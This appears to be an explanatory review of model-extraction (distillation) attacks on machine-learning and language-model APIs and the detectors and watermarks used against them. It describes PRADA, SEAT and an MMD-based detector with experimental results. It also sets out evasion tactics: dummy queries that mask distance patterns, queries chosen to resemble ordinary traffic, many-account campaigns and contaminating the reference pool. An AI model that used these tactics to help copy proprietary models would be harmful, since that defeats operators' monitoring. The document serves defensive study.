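# Can model extraction be detected, and would detection make watermarks unnecessary?

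## Model extraction and the ways of countering it

In model extraction, someone who can only query a machine-learning model copies its behavior by training another model on the answers. Researchers call the original model the victim and the copy a surrogate. The operator is whoever runs the victim and sees the queries.

Extraction is possible because companies sell access to models whose inner workings they keep secret. Customers use a prediction API, a web interface that takes an input and returns the model's output, usually at a price per query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described the danger at a time when Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand queries. The services it examined returned a label, such as "spam", and a confidence value, the model's probability for that label to many decimal places.

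An attacker can recover a simple model completely from the precise probabilities it returns. A logistic regression multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Anyone who receives *p* can calculate *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each answer gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, which are the weights and the constant. With *d* + 1 random queries, the attacker can almost always solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits in their own account on Amazon's service and recovered an exact equivalent with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

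Nobody recovers a whole large language model this way. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences for such models, researchers came closest in 2024, when they extracted the projection layers (the part that turns a model's internal state into scores for the next word) of some commercial models. An attacker can realistically copy only a language model's behaviour. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) distinguishes two senses of copying behaviour. A surrogate has accuracy if it does the task as well as the victim, and fidelity if it gives the victim's answers, including the mistakes.

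The usual way to extract a language model is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation both as an established way to make small, cheap models perform well and as a way to take proprietary capabilities without authorisation. The computation is the same in both cases and only the permission differs, so an operator trying to detect extraction cannot tell forbidden distillation from the permitted kind by technique alone.

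### One extraction, start to finish

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide an extraction into four stages. In their experiments, for example, the victim was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which the simulated attacker could reach only by sending and receiving text. The surrogate started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions. The attacker could send up to 1,000 queries.

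1. *Choosing queries.* The plainest attack in the benchmark, SeqKD, took its queries from a ready-made pool. Four fifths of the pool came from recorded conversations between people and chatbots, the rest from public collections of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. Another attack, QEDKS, wrote its own: it expanded three seed questions into 498 more by filling in templates, and added 499 follow-up questions.

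2. *Collecting answers.* The victim replied to each query with up to 1,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker need not ask each question only once. Libon and colleagues therefore count the calls an attacker can make separately from the distinct prompts the attacker possesses, since good prompts are costly to produce and a bad answer may be worth a second call.

3. *Training the surrogate.* SeqKD made a single pass over the thousand question-and-answer pairs, adjusting the surrogate towards the victim's reply each time. This happens on the attacker's own computers.

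4. *Testing it.* The finished surrogate averaged 61.1% on six public benchmarks. On 3,000 further prompts its answers had a similarity to the victim's of 0.337, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and unrelated text scores about 0.

A third attack, Model Leeching, reduces the victim's replies to the bare answer before training. Its surrogate had almost the same accuracy, 61.05%, but a similarity of only 0.073. Two copies can therefore be equally accurate even if one resembles the original much less, which matters for anyone trying to recognise a copy later. Most of the accuracy probably came from the starting model, since a SeqKD surrogate scored 60.7% when trained on 100 answers and 60.5% when trained on 10,000. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how attacks and defences compare than of how much an attacker can steal with a thousand queries.

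### Where the defences come in

The operator sees the first two of these four stages, through the queries and the answers. It cannot see the training, and it sees the surrogate only if the attacker releases it or sells access to it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts defences largely by when they act.

Query detection is the earliest step in countering extraction. The operator judges from the submitted queries whether they serve extraction, ideally before answering them. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that monitoring and watermarks only supply signals or evidence, and somebody must act on them. The operator can refuse to answer, slow the customer down or close the account. A gentler response is to pass the request to another model. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on protecting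 image generators, cites the example of the AI company Anthropic, where requests to Claude Fable 5 that are flagged as distillation go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

At the second stage the operator can also withhold or alter part of the answer. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues tested the obvious remedy at the time, withholding confidence values. Their attacks then needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but for several kinds of model they still produced surrogates that agreed with the victim on more than 99% of possible inputs. Many operators of language models have also restricted access to word probabilities, and OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning in place of the reasoning itself.

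Altering answers is a more ambitious defence, which aims to keep the text useful to readers but make it poor training material. The results so far depend heavily on the attack. When Liu and colleagues applied one such method, antidistillation sampling, the accuracy of the QEDKS surrogate fell from 63.3% to 59.8%, while that of a surrogate from another attack, SODA, rose slightly. Unless the operator already knows whom to suspect, honest customers also get the altered answers.

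The remaining defences try to identify the surrogate once it exists. A watermark is a secret pattern in the victim's answers, such as a faint preference for certain words. A surrogate trained on those answers should pick up the pattern, and the operator can later test for it. Fingerprinting tests a suspect model without a planted pattern. The operator asks the model test questions and checks whether its answers resemble the victim's more closely than chance or common ancestry would explain.

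Watermarks become useful at the fourth stage of this timeline, but the operator must insert them at the second, when it may not know which customers are extracting the model. An operator who waits for a reason to watermark will already have sent customers unmarked answers.

### Two ways of being wrong

A single extraction query, such as a medical question or a sentence from an encyclopaedia, seldom looks suspicious. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) conclude that a detector should instead assess a traffic window, which is a batch of queries from one or many accounts. They treat a window as a mixture in which a fraction *ρ* of the queries come from an attacker and the rest from ordinary customers.

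Two probabilities then describe a detector. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm when *ρ* is greater than zero, and it normally depends on the size of *ρ*. The false-positive rate is the probability of an alarm when *ρ* is zero, meaning that every query in the window is legitimate. Both rates can be defined the same way for accounts or single requests. Neither means much alone, since a detector that raised an alarm at every window would have a perfect detection rate. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore set a maximum false-positive rate first and then look for the highest detection rate within that limit.

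Researchers estimate the rates by counting. Liu and colleagues split each attack's 1,000 queries into 20 windows of 50, and held back four windows of legitimate queries to test for false alarms. The counts below are for two older detectors: PRADA, which examines the distances between a customer's queries, and SEAT, which looks for queries that are too similar.

| Detector and attack | Extraction windows flagged | Detection rate | Legitimate windows flagged | False-positive rate |
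|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, against QEDKS | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| SEAT, against SeqKD | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| PRADA, against SeqKD | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1 of 4 | 25% |

SEAT detected every window of the attack that generated its own questions and missed nearly all windows of the attack that took them from a pool made up mostly of real conversations. The right-hand columns are much weaker evidence because they cover only four windows of legitimate traffic. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all legitimate windows would still pass four independent ones without a false alarm one time in sixteen. The false-positive rate of zero therefore does not show that customers would not be wrongly flagged.

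### What "detected" can mean

People say that extraction "was detected" when they mean quite different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

People who say that extraction has been detected may mean that a query or a window of queries is suspicious. A query detector shows only that the queries, taken together, are unlike the ordinary traffic on which the operator calibrated it. Queries from a new kind of legitimate customer could also be unlike that traffic. If the window mixes several accounts, the alarm does not even show whose queries caused it.

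An operator that reports detecting extraction may mean that a particular customer is extracting the model. This is a claim about who is sending the queries and what they intend to do with the answers. To support it, the operator has to link the queries to a person or firm, which is hard when they are spread over many accounts, as in the campaigns against language models that companies disclosed in 2026. The operator also has to rule out innocent explanations. A firm that runs a thousand test questions through a model before buying a subscription may send much the same queries as a firm that will train on the replies.

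Detection may also mean showing that a finished model is a copy. The evidence then comes from the suspect model, which the operator must at least be able to query. A positive result would show that the model descends from the victim, but not necessarily who collected the answers or that they lacked permission. Such a test can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues tried DuFFin, a fingerprinting method that scores a suspect by how often it agrees with the victim on 508 multiple-choice questions. Three genuine surrogates scored between 0.25 and 0.47. A model from the same developer and model family as the victim, which the experimenters had not extracted from it, scored 0.71.

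Detection acts before or during an extraction, and a watermark acts afterwards. The value of watermarks therefore seems to depend on how often detection fails. If operators stopped nearly every extraction in time, watermarks would have few surrogates to expose. By 2019, researchers had argued the converse, that watermarks are worth studying because some attackers escape detection.

However, the need for watermarks depends less on detection than it appears to. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitor may raise its alarm only after the attacker has collected enough answers, which is too late to prevent the extraction. They also note that a watermark is useless if the attacker never makes the copy public. Neither defence therefore works against an undetected extraction whose copy is kept for private use, however good the watermark. Before we can say which extractions detection would fail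 to stop, and whether a watermark would help against them, we need to know which attackers an operator can detect from their queries, how many answers those attackers will have by then, and how many honest customers the operator would wrongly suspect.

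## How detectors tell extraction queries from ordinary ones

### Why one query is not enough

A single extraction query seldom looks suspicious. *DistillGuard* makes the stronger claim that, to the operator, a distillation query is "indistinguishable from a legitimate one".

Extraction queries mostly do not look odd when scored one at a time. Liu, Guo and Dong tried two existing methods that score the oddness of a single text. DATE uses a small language model, trained on ordinary queries, to check whether the words of a text belong together. The other method uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a text's embedding lies from the centre of the ordinary ones. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When one extraction query and one ordinary query are picked at random, DATE gives the extraction query the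 higher score 49.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and the Mahalanobis distance does so 70.1% of the time. Other researchers had reported more than 97% for the same distance on its original task, which was picking out requests that a dialogue system does not support.

Even with a better score, raising an alarm for every odd query would swamp the security team, because ordinary customers send odd queries too. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, and so chose to monitor each user's image queries as a group.

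But extraction needs many queries, and the attacker chooses them for what they will teach the surrogate. This can create patterns across the queries that are not visible in any single one. The attacker's queries may be related to one another in a way that a customer's are not, and PRADA and SEAT rely on this. The collection as a whole may also differ from what customers usually ask, even if each query looks harmless, and the 2026 detector of Liu, Guo and Dong relies on that difference.

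### PRADA and the distances between images

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) described what they believed to be the first general detector of extraction. At the time, researchers worried mainly about image classifiers and assumed that an attacker had only a handful of real images. Such an attacker makes more images by altering those. In the attack that Juuti and colleagues call PAPERNOT, the attacker works out which direction of change in each pixel would most disturb the surrogate's answer, then moves every pixel by a tenth of its range in that direction.

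Making each new query by changing every pixel of an earlier image by 0.1 leaves a regular pattern of distances. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the new image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the image it was made from, or a little less if some pixels were already at the end of their range. About the same distance recurs over thousands of queries, which doesn't happen with ordinary images.

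PRADA searches for such regularity in five steps, separately for each customer:

1. The victim classifies the incoming image, say as a "7".
2. PRADA calculates the distance from this image to the nearest stored image that the same customer sent and the victim also classified as a "7".
3. It adds this distance to the customer's list. It also stores the image itself, unless the image is so close to an earlier one that storing it would add little.
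4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. The test yields a number *W* between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the distances follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).
5. If *W* falls below a threshold *δ*, which the operator has chosen beforehand, PRADA raises the alarm.

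Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's images to follow a bell curve, because the distance between two random points in a bounded space nearly does. That result concerns random pairs, though, and PRADA records each image's distance to the *nearest* earlier one, so the expectation can only be checked empirically. It mostly held on their data. With *δ* at 0.96, PRADA detected PAPERNOT against a digit classifier after 120 queries and raised no false alarm on simulated honest customers.

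The first 100 of those 120 queries were real images, so the alarm came soon after the attacker began sending manufactured ones. In the attack on a road-sign classifier, the attacker had 430 real images, and the alarm came at query 430. PRADA therefore detects the switch from real images to manufactured ones, which an attacker with enough real images never has to make. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a later defence, reports that PRADA is insensitive to Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends real photographs from an unrelated collection.

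The road-sign tests also showed a trade-off in setting the threshold, *δ*. One attack, T-RND, changed its images in such large steps that the resulting distances fit the natural pattern, and PRADA missed it at *δ* = 0.87. At 0.94, PRADA caught it after 440 queries. Juuti and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. At 0.94, these legitimate queries set off many false alarms, because a camera on a moving car produces near-copies of its own images, much as an attacker does.

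An attacker who knows the method can also hide the spike by sending dummy queries that fill out the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues calculated that PAPERNOT would need 14,274 dummies to hide its 1,600 useful queries against the digit classifier. Across all the attacks, the dummies numbered three to ten times the original queries. These figures are minimums, because the researchers calculated the distances the dummies would need but did not have to produce images at those distances. Several simple ways of producing such images failed.

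### SEAT and near-duplicates

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) counts near-duplicate queries rather than relying on a bell curve. It runs every query from an account through an encoder trained to give an image and a slightly altered version of it nearly the same embedding. The operator counts the pairs of queries whose embeddings are closer than a cutoff and treats an account with too many such pairs as suspect.

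SEAT worked well on images. According to Liu, Guo and Dong's summary of the original experiments, its false-positive rate was below 0.05% on thirteen sets of harmless image queries, and an attacker who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. But SEAT depends on the same habit of attackers as PRADA does, and Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *HODA* that it is ineffective if the attacker sends natural images that do not resemble one another.

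### Comparing whole collections: the MMD detector

Liu, Guo and Dong make no assumption about how an attacker produces queries. Their detector tests only whether a window of traffic as a whole resembles ordinary traffic, and the operator can set it up with just a store of past queries believed to be legitimate. It makes the comparison using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic that Pal and colleagues had already applied to image queries.

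The detector first converts every query into an embedding with a small public model, bge-small-en-v1.5, and scales all embeddings to the same length. It then needs a measure of how similar two embeddings *x* and *y* are. This is the kernel

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²),

which equals 1 if the embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *σ* determines how quickly it falls. Liu, Guo and Dong take a typical distance between ordinary queries as the base value and average four kernels, with half, one, two and four times that bandwidth, so that not too much hangs on a single choice.

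Now take a reference batch of ordinary queries and a window to be judged. Let *A* be the average kernel value over all pairs of different queries within the reference batch, *B* the same average within the window, and *C* the average over all pairs with one query from each. Then

MMD² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*.

If both collections come from the same source, a query is on average as similar to queries in the other collection as to those in its own, so *A*, *B* and *C* are about equal and the sum is about zero. If the sources differ, *C* is smaller and the sum is positive.

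A single reference batch might be atypical, so the detector draws 20, each as large as the window, and averages the window's MMD² against each of them to get its score. To set the threshold, the detector draws two batches of past ordinary queries, calculates the MMD² between them, repeats this 1,000 times, and takes the 95th percentile of the results. The operator needs no examples of attacks because the threshold comes from ordinary traffic alone. The detector raises an alarm when a window's score exceeds the threshold.

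Suppose, for example, that customers ask about travel and cooking equally often, and that the kernel is 0.8 for two queries on the same topic and 0.2 for two on different topics. The reference batch has two travel queries and two cooking queries. Two of its six pairs share a topic, so *A* = (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/6 = 0.4. Now suppose an attacker wants to copy the model's skill in algebra.

| Window of four queries | *B* | *C* | MMD² |
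|---|---|---|---|
| 2 travel, 2 cooking | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 algebra, 2 travel, 1 cooking | 0.3 | 0.425 | −0.15 |
| 2 algebra, 1 travel, 1 cooking | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 algebra | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The negative values arise because *A* and *B* leave out the comparison of each query with itself. This makes the average result for ordinary batches exactly zero, so some values must fall below it. Across every possible pair of ordinary four-query batches, the 95% threshold is 0.6, because four customers in a row quite often happen to ask about the same thing. The window of pure algebra exceeds this threshold, while the window that is half algebra falls well below it.

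Attacks are hard to detect when the window is small or when the attacker's queries are diluted with ordinary ones. If a fraction *ρ* of a large window comes from the attacker, the expected MMD² is *ρ*² times what it would be for a pure attack, which is a hundredth at a share of 10% and a four-hundredth at 5%. Chance differences between ordinary batches shrink in proportion to the number of queries *n* in a batch. Detectability therefore depends roughly on *ρ*²*n*, so if an attacker halves the share, the operator needs windows four times as large to compensate.

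### What the experiments found

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on fourteen pairs of query collections, each with one set of extraction queries and one set of ordinary queries. The extraction queries came from four published attacks on language models. For every pair, they put 80% of the ordinary queries into the reference pool and kept the rest to measure false alarms. They then assembled 50 windows of ordinary queries, 50 of only extraction queries, and 50 for each of several mixtures, with 1,500 queries in each window. They ran the whole procedure three times with different random draws.

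The detector flagged every window in which extraction queries made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the total. It flagged 93.7% of windows when the share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5% (75 extraction queries among 1,425 others). It also flagged six of 2,100 ordinary windows, a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

The detector produced far fewer false alarms than the 5% its threshold implies, probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while a window's score is an average of 20, and averages vary less. When Liu, Guo and Dong used one reference batch instead of 20, the false-positive rate rose to 5.3%. The lower rate is an advantage, as long as comparisons with other methods take it into account.

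The good results depend on large windows. In a separate test on five of the fourteen pairs, shrinking the window from 1,500 queries to 100 reduced the detection rate from 93.6% to 4.8% at an attack share of 10%, and from 74.4% to 1.2% at 5%. The last figure is hardly distinguishable from the false-positive rate, which stayed between 0 and 1.2%. All four detection rates fall in the order that *ρ*²*n* predicts:

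| Window size *n* | Attack share *ρ* | *ρ*²*n* | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

Small windows were enough to detect concentrated attacks, since the detection rate was close to 100% for every window size once a quarter of the queries came from the attacker. But an attacker who extracts a model with 1,000 queries from a single account, as in the previous section's example, finishes before that account fills a 1,500-query window.

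Other choices mattered less. With four alternative embedding models, the false-positive rate was between 0.3% and 1.7%, though the detection rate at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%. On the five pairs, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised the detection rate at that share from 74.4% to 83.6% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 1.6%.

#### An attacker who tries to blend in

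Liu, Guo and Dong also gave the attacker some knowledge of the detector. In this test, the victim model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker used MeaeQ, a method that selects useful queries from a large collection of Wikipedia text. One evasive version of MeaeQ penalized queries that would increase the MMD, and another prioritized queries close to ordinary traffic.

| Attack | Detection rate at 5% share | Detection rate at 10% and above | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
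|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84.0% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| With MMD penalty | 70.0% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to ordinary traffic | 78.0% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Evasion hurt the attacker more than it helped here. Guessing would get about half of such reviews right. The original surrogate was about 26 points better than guessing, while the evasive ones were about 17 points better, so evasion lost about a third of what the extraction had gained. The attacker escaped a few more alarms at the lowest share and no more at higher ones.

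It would be rash to generalise from this result, because the attacker had to imitate film reviews with sentences from an encyclopaedia. The sentences that most resemble reviews may not be the most useful for training the surrogate. An attacker with actual film reviews would not have to choose between resemblance and usefulness. Liu, Guo and Dong describe the test as representative rather than exhaustive, and say a stronger attacker might try paraphrasing or larger query pools.

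#### A reference pool with attackers in it

The threshold's reliability depends on the ordinary traffic used to set it, and an operator cannot be certain that past traffic was free of extraction. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore mixed extraction queries into the reference pool and recalculated the threshold.

| Extraction queries in the reference pool | Ordinary windows flagged | Windows with 5% share flagged | Windows with 10% share flagged |
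|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

At 1%, the damage was limited, though detection of the most diluted attacks fell by half. At 5%, the detector flagged most of the benign windows and almost none of those with a 5% attack share. At 10%, it flagged nearly all the benign windows and none of those with a 10% attack share.

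The alarm rate depends on the gap between the attack share in the window and the attack share in the reference pool, regardless of which is larger. With no gap, the rate is about 1% or less. With a gap of five percentage points, it is about 60% (57.4% to 62.7%), whether the window has 5% and the pool none or the reverse. With a gap of ten points, it is 90% or more. The formula implies this symmetry, because swapping the reference batch and the window leaves MMD² unchanged. The statistic doesn't identify which side contains the attack, so the operator attributes an alarm to the window only because they believe the reference pool is clean.

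Windows made up entirely of extraction queries still raised the alarm every time, even when 10% of the reference pool was contaminated. The danger is that an attacker starts slowly while the operator is still collecting reference traffic, or that the attacker's queries enter the pool when the operator refreshes it. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend a trusted initial collection and controlled updates. That helps with contamination, but customers' interests drift, so an operator who updates rarely to keep attackers out will be comparing new traffic with an old record.

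### The image detectors on text

The older methods PRADA and SEAT did not usefully distinguish attackers from ordinary users when Liu, Guo and Dong applied them to the same text queries, keeping the original scoring and judging each user as a whole. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers' query streams and 51.6% of ordinary ones, so it was slightly less likely to flag an attacker. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of ordinary users.

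PRADA and SEAT detected attackers who changed an image's pixels by a fixed step, which made their queries regularly spaced. Attackers don't extract a language model by changing sentences in fixed steps, and questions taken from an encyclopaedia don't have that regular spacing.

To make the comparison fairer, Liu, Guo and Dong then adapted the old scores to the new setting. They gave every method the same embeddings and windows of 1,500 queries, and set each method's threshold using ordinary traffic. They also averaged the Mahalanobis distance over each window.

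| Method | False-positive rate | Detection rate at 5% share | At 10% share | Pure extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

SEAT now detects pure extraction perfectly, but only because the adapted version raises the alarm when a window has unusually few similar pairs of queries, as well as when it has unusually many. When it checked only for unusually many, it detected 64.3% of the pure extraction windows, which is what one would get if it succeeded on nine of the fourteen attacker-customer pairs and failed on the other five. In the failures, the attackers repeated themselves less than the customers did, the opposite of what SEAT was designed to detect.

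MMD has the best combination of figures in the table, but its lead is hard to judge because the methods operate at very different false-positive rates. The Mahalanobis distance detects more of the 5% windows but raises nearly fifty times as many false alarms. The table doesn't compare the methods at the same false-positive rate, which would show which one separates the traffic best. MMD is still the only usable method in the table for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

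### Does the test detect extraction, or only a different dataset?

An alarm shows only that queries differ from the operator's ordinary traffic. Similarly, if the experiments took extraction queries from one source and ordinary queries from another, a detector might have scored perfectly just by telling the sources apart.

In twelve of the fourteen pairs of attack and ordinary queries, the attacker's queries derive from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, either as recognisable text or as strings of random words. The ordinary queries are entries from research datasets, such as film reviews, news items, or posts collected to study hate speech, because these are the inputs the victim models were built to handle. Only one of the fourteen pairs uses questions that real people put to a chatbot. In most of the others, the detector only had to tell encyclopaedia text or random words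 from the entries of a research dataset.

The results for individual pairs make the worry more concrete:

| Ordinary queries | Extraction queries | Detection rate at 5% share | At 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | SQuAD questions inside a fixed template | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Wikipedia text | 100% | 100% |
| Medical questions to a chatbot | Medical questions generated by the attacker | 46.7% | 100% |
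| News items (AG News) | Wikipedia text | 28.0% | 99.3% |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | Wikipedia text | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ) | Wikipedia text | 4.0% | 51.3% |

Detection averaged 93.7% at a 10% share, but twelve pairs reached 99% or more while two fell to between 50% and 61%. Those two combined SQuAD and BoolQ with Wikipedia text, so the ordinary queries and the extraction queries both derived from Wikipedia. Detection was worst where the sources were most alike, even though the attacker's purpose was the same in every pair.

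In the top row, the attacker and the customers ask the same kind of question, but the attacker wraps each one in a standard set of instructions. The detector found the attacker's queries every time, even at a 5% share, almost certainly because of those instructions. Plenty of legitimate software also wraps each user's question in fixed instructions before sending it to a language model, so a new business customer running such software could look very much like that attacker.

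The medical pair is the closest to a fair test, because both sets of questions cover the same subject and the ordinary ones are real. The detector did well on it at shares of 10% and above. At 5%, its detection rate was 46.7%, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the three random draws. Even here, a program generated the extraction questions and people typed the ordinary ones, so a difference in style may partly explain the results.

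The false-positive rate has the same weakness. The windows used to test for false alarms were drawn at random from the same dataset as the reference pool, so the rate measures only how often chance sets off the detector. It doesn't measure how often the detector would flag a customer with a new interest, because the data included no such customer. An experiment could separate extraction from novelty by calibrating the detector on one harmless dataset and testing it on another, but none of the fourteen pairs does this. The detector would probably flag harmless queries in such a test, since a publisher who sent encyclopaedia entries to a film-review classifier, out of curiosity or by mistake, would submit text much like the attacker's.

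Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, has since run the MMD test on real traffic, using 24 weeks of conversations from WildChat, a public log of people using a chatbot. Khilar added 50 accounts controlled by a simulated attacker to each week. Each sent as many queries as an ordinary user, and together they made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in the window. Khilar counted a detection only if the test raised an alarm with the attacker's accounts included and no alarm without them.

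| What the inserted accounts asked | Weeks in which MMD detected them |
|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems (MetaMathQA) | 60% |
| Generated programming tasks (Magicoder) | 32% |
| Real users' prompts from one narrow topic | 27% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects (Alpaca) | 1% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 1% |

These rates are far below those of Liu, Guo and Dong at comparable shares. The false alarms are worse, with a false-positive rate of 11.6% when Khilar had set the threshold for 1%. Real users change what they ask from week to week, and groups of them ask about the same subject at the same time, neither of which happens in random draws from a fixed dataset.

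The order of the rows supports the objection rather well. People use the Alpaca instructions to train one model on another's answers, yet the test almost never flagged them, because they cover many subjects, as ordinary traffic does. It far more often flagged real prompts on a single narrow topic, which nobody had written for extraction. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues supports the same objection, since both MMD and SEAT detected QEDKS queries but mostly missed SeqKD queries.

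Khilar found the same problem in a second detector of a different design, which looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual when taken together. Khilar had expected it to respond to something specific to machine-generated training data, but it responded at least as strongly to school mathematics problems written by people. When harmless accounts used the same problems to test the model's ability, the detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Khilar concludes that it detects a coordinated shift of topic rather than extraction.

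The MMD detector is still useful, even though it detects unusual mixes of queries rather than extraction itself, because extraction produces such mixes more often than ordinary use does. It produces them when the attacker wants one narrow skill, relies on templates, or has no access to realistic questions. If the attacker's queries then make up at least 10% of those tested, the test has a good chance of detecting them within 1,500 queries. But an alarm is evidence of extraction only to the extent that attackers cannot, or do not bother to, ask what customers ask.

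## What an attacker must lack for detection to work

PRADA caught attackers who had run out of real images, and the MMD detector did best when the attacker had only encyclopaedia text to send to a film-review classifier. Security researchers call such an attacker a constrained adversary, meaning one whom the analysis assumes to lack some resource or knowledge. A detection rate holds only for the attacker assumed in the test, so an operator can rely on it only if real attackers lack the same things.

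### Describing the attacker

Libon and colleagues propose that every evaluation of a defence state three things about the attacker. The query budget *Q* is the number of calls the attacker can make to the victim. The data budget *D* is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile *P* describes what customers can send, what the operator does to the model's output, and what customers get back. The proposal sets no limit on what the attacker does on their own computers, since the operator cannot restrict it.

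Libon and colleagues were writing about defences that alter answers, and their test case, antidistillation sampling, shows why assumptions about the attacker matter. The original evaluation used an attacker who sent each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once, and the surrogate lost about 40% of its accuracy. Libon and colleagues tested the same defence against an attacker who made twice as many calls with the same problems and tidied up the answers before training. At the defence's three mildest settings, this attacker recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

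The framework applies fairly well to query detection. Libon and colleagues suggest treating an operator's monitoring as a limit on the attacker's budget, and a detector that closes an account after 100 queries does cut *Q* to 100 for that account. The interface profile affects how much the surrogate learns from each answer, and therefore how many queries the detector will have to examine. An attacker with more calls than prompts has to repeat prompts, and SEAT counts near-duplicates.

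It needs two additions, though. The data budget counts prompts without asking whether they resemble what customers send. A million strings of random words would be a large data budget, and a detector would notice them at once. Libon and colleagues also treat extra accounts simply as a way to get more queries, whereas a detector may respond very differently to 50,000 queries from one account and the same 50,000 from fifty. For detection, then, an evaluation should say which of these constraints it assumes:

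- *Realistic data.* The attacker has too few queries like those of ordinary customers.
- *Knowledge of the detector.* The attacker does not know how the operator judges queries, or that it judges them at all.
- *Query budget.* The attacker can afford only so many queries.
- *Form of the answers.* The attacker gets less than the model could reveal, such as a label without its probability.
- *Number of accounts.* The attacker must send everything from one account or a few.

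### Realistic data

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) examines how much detection depends on the attacker's data. It studies Knockoff nets, an attack that sends the victim model real photographs from an unrelated collection. The attacker doesn't need to know what the model is for, or even what its labels mean. A road-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a dog must still divide its probabilities among 43 signs, and those probabilities carry information about how it responds to shapes and colours. The attacker collects them for a large and varied set of photographs, then further trains a public image model to reproduce them.

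Atli and colleagues built five victim models and sent each one 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection covering 1,000 kinds of object. As a defence, they put a second classifier in front of the victim. To build it, they froze another public image model and trained only a new final layer to separate the victim's training images ("in-distribution") from 90,000 ImageNet photographs ("out-of-distribution"). They tested it on unseen images from the victim's dataset, which represented honest customers' queries, and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs, which represented the attacker's.

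| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Attack images flagged | Honest images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, 43 kinds | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 1% |
| Eye disease in retina scans, 5 classes | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 1% |
| Animals and vehicles, 10 kinds | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 4% |
| Birds, 200 species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 7% |
| Varied objects, 256 kinds | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 44% |

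The attack and the detector each worked well on four of the five models, but the detector failed on the model for varied objects. ImageNet contains 42% of the categories in that model's dataset and only 1% of the bird species. Three existing methods did no better on varied objects. When Atli and colleagues set their false-positive rate at 5%, the methods caught between 5% and 13% of the attack images. The detector suits specialised classifiers, to which most photographs are irrelevant, whereas hardly any question is irrelevant to a general-purpose language model.

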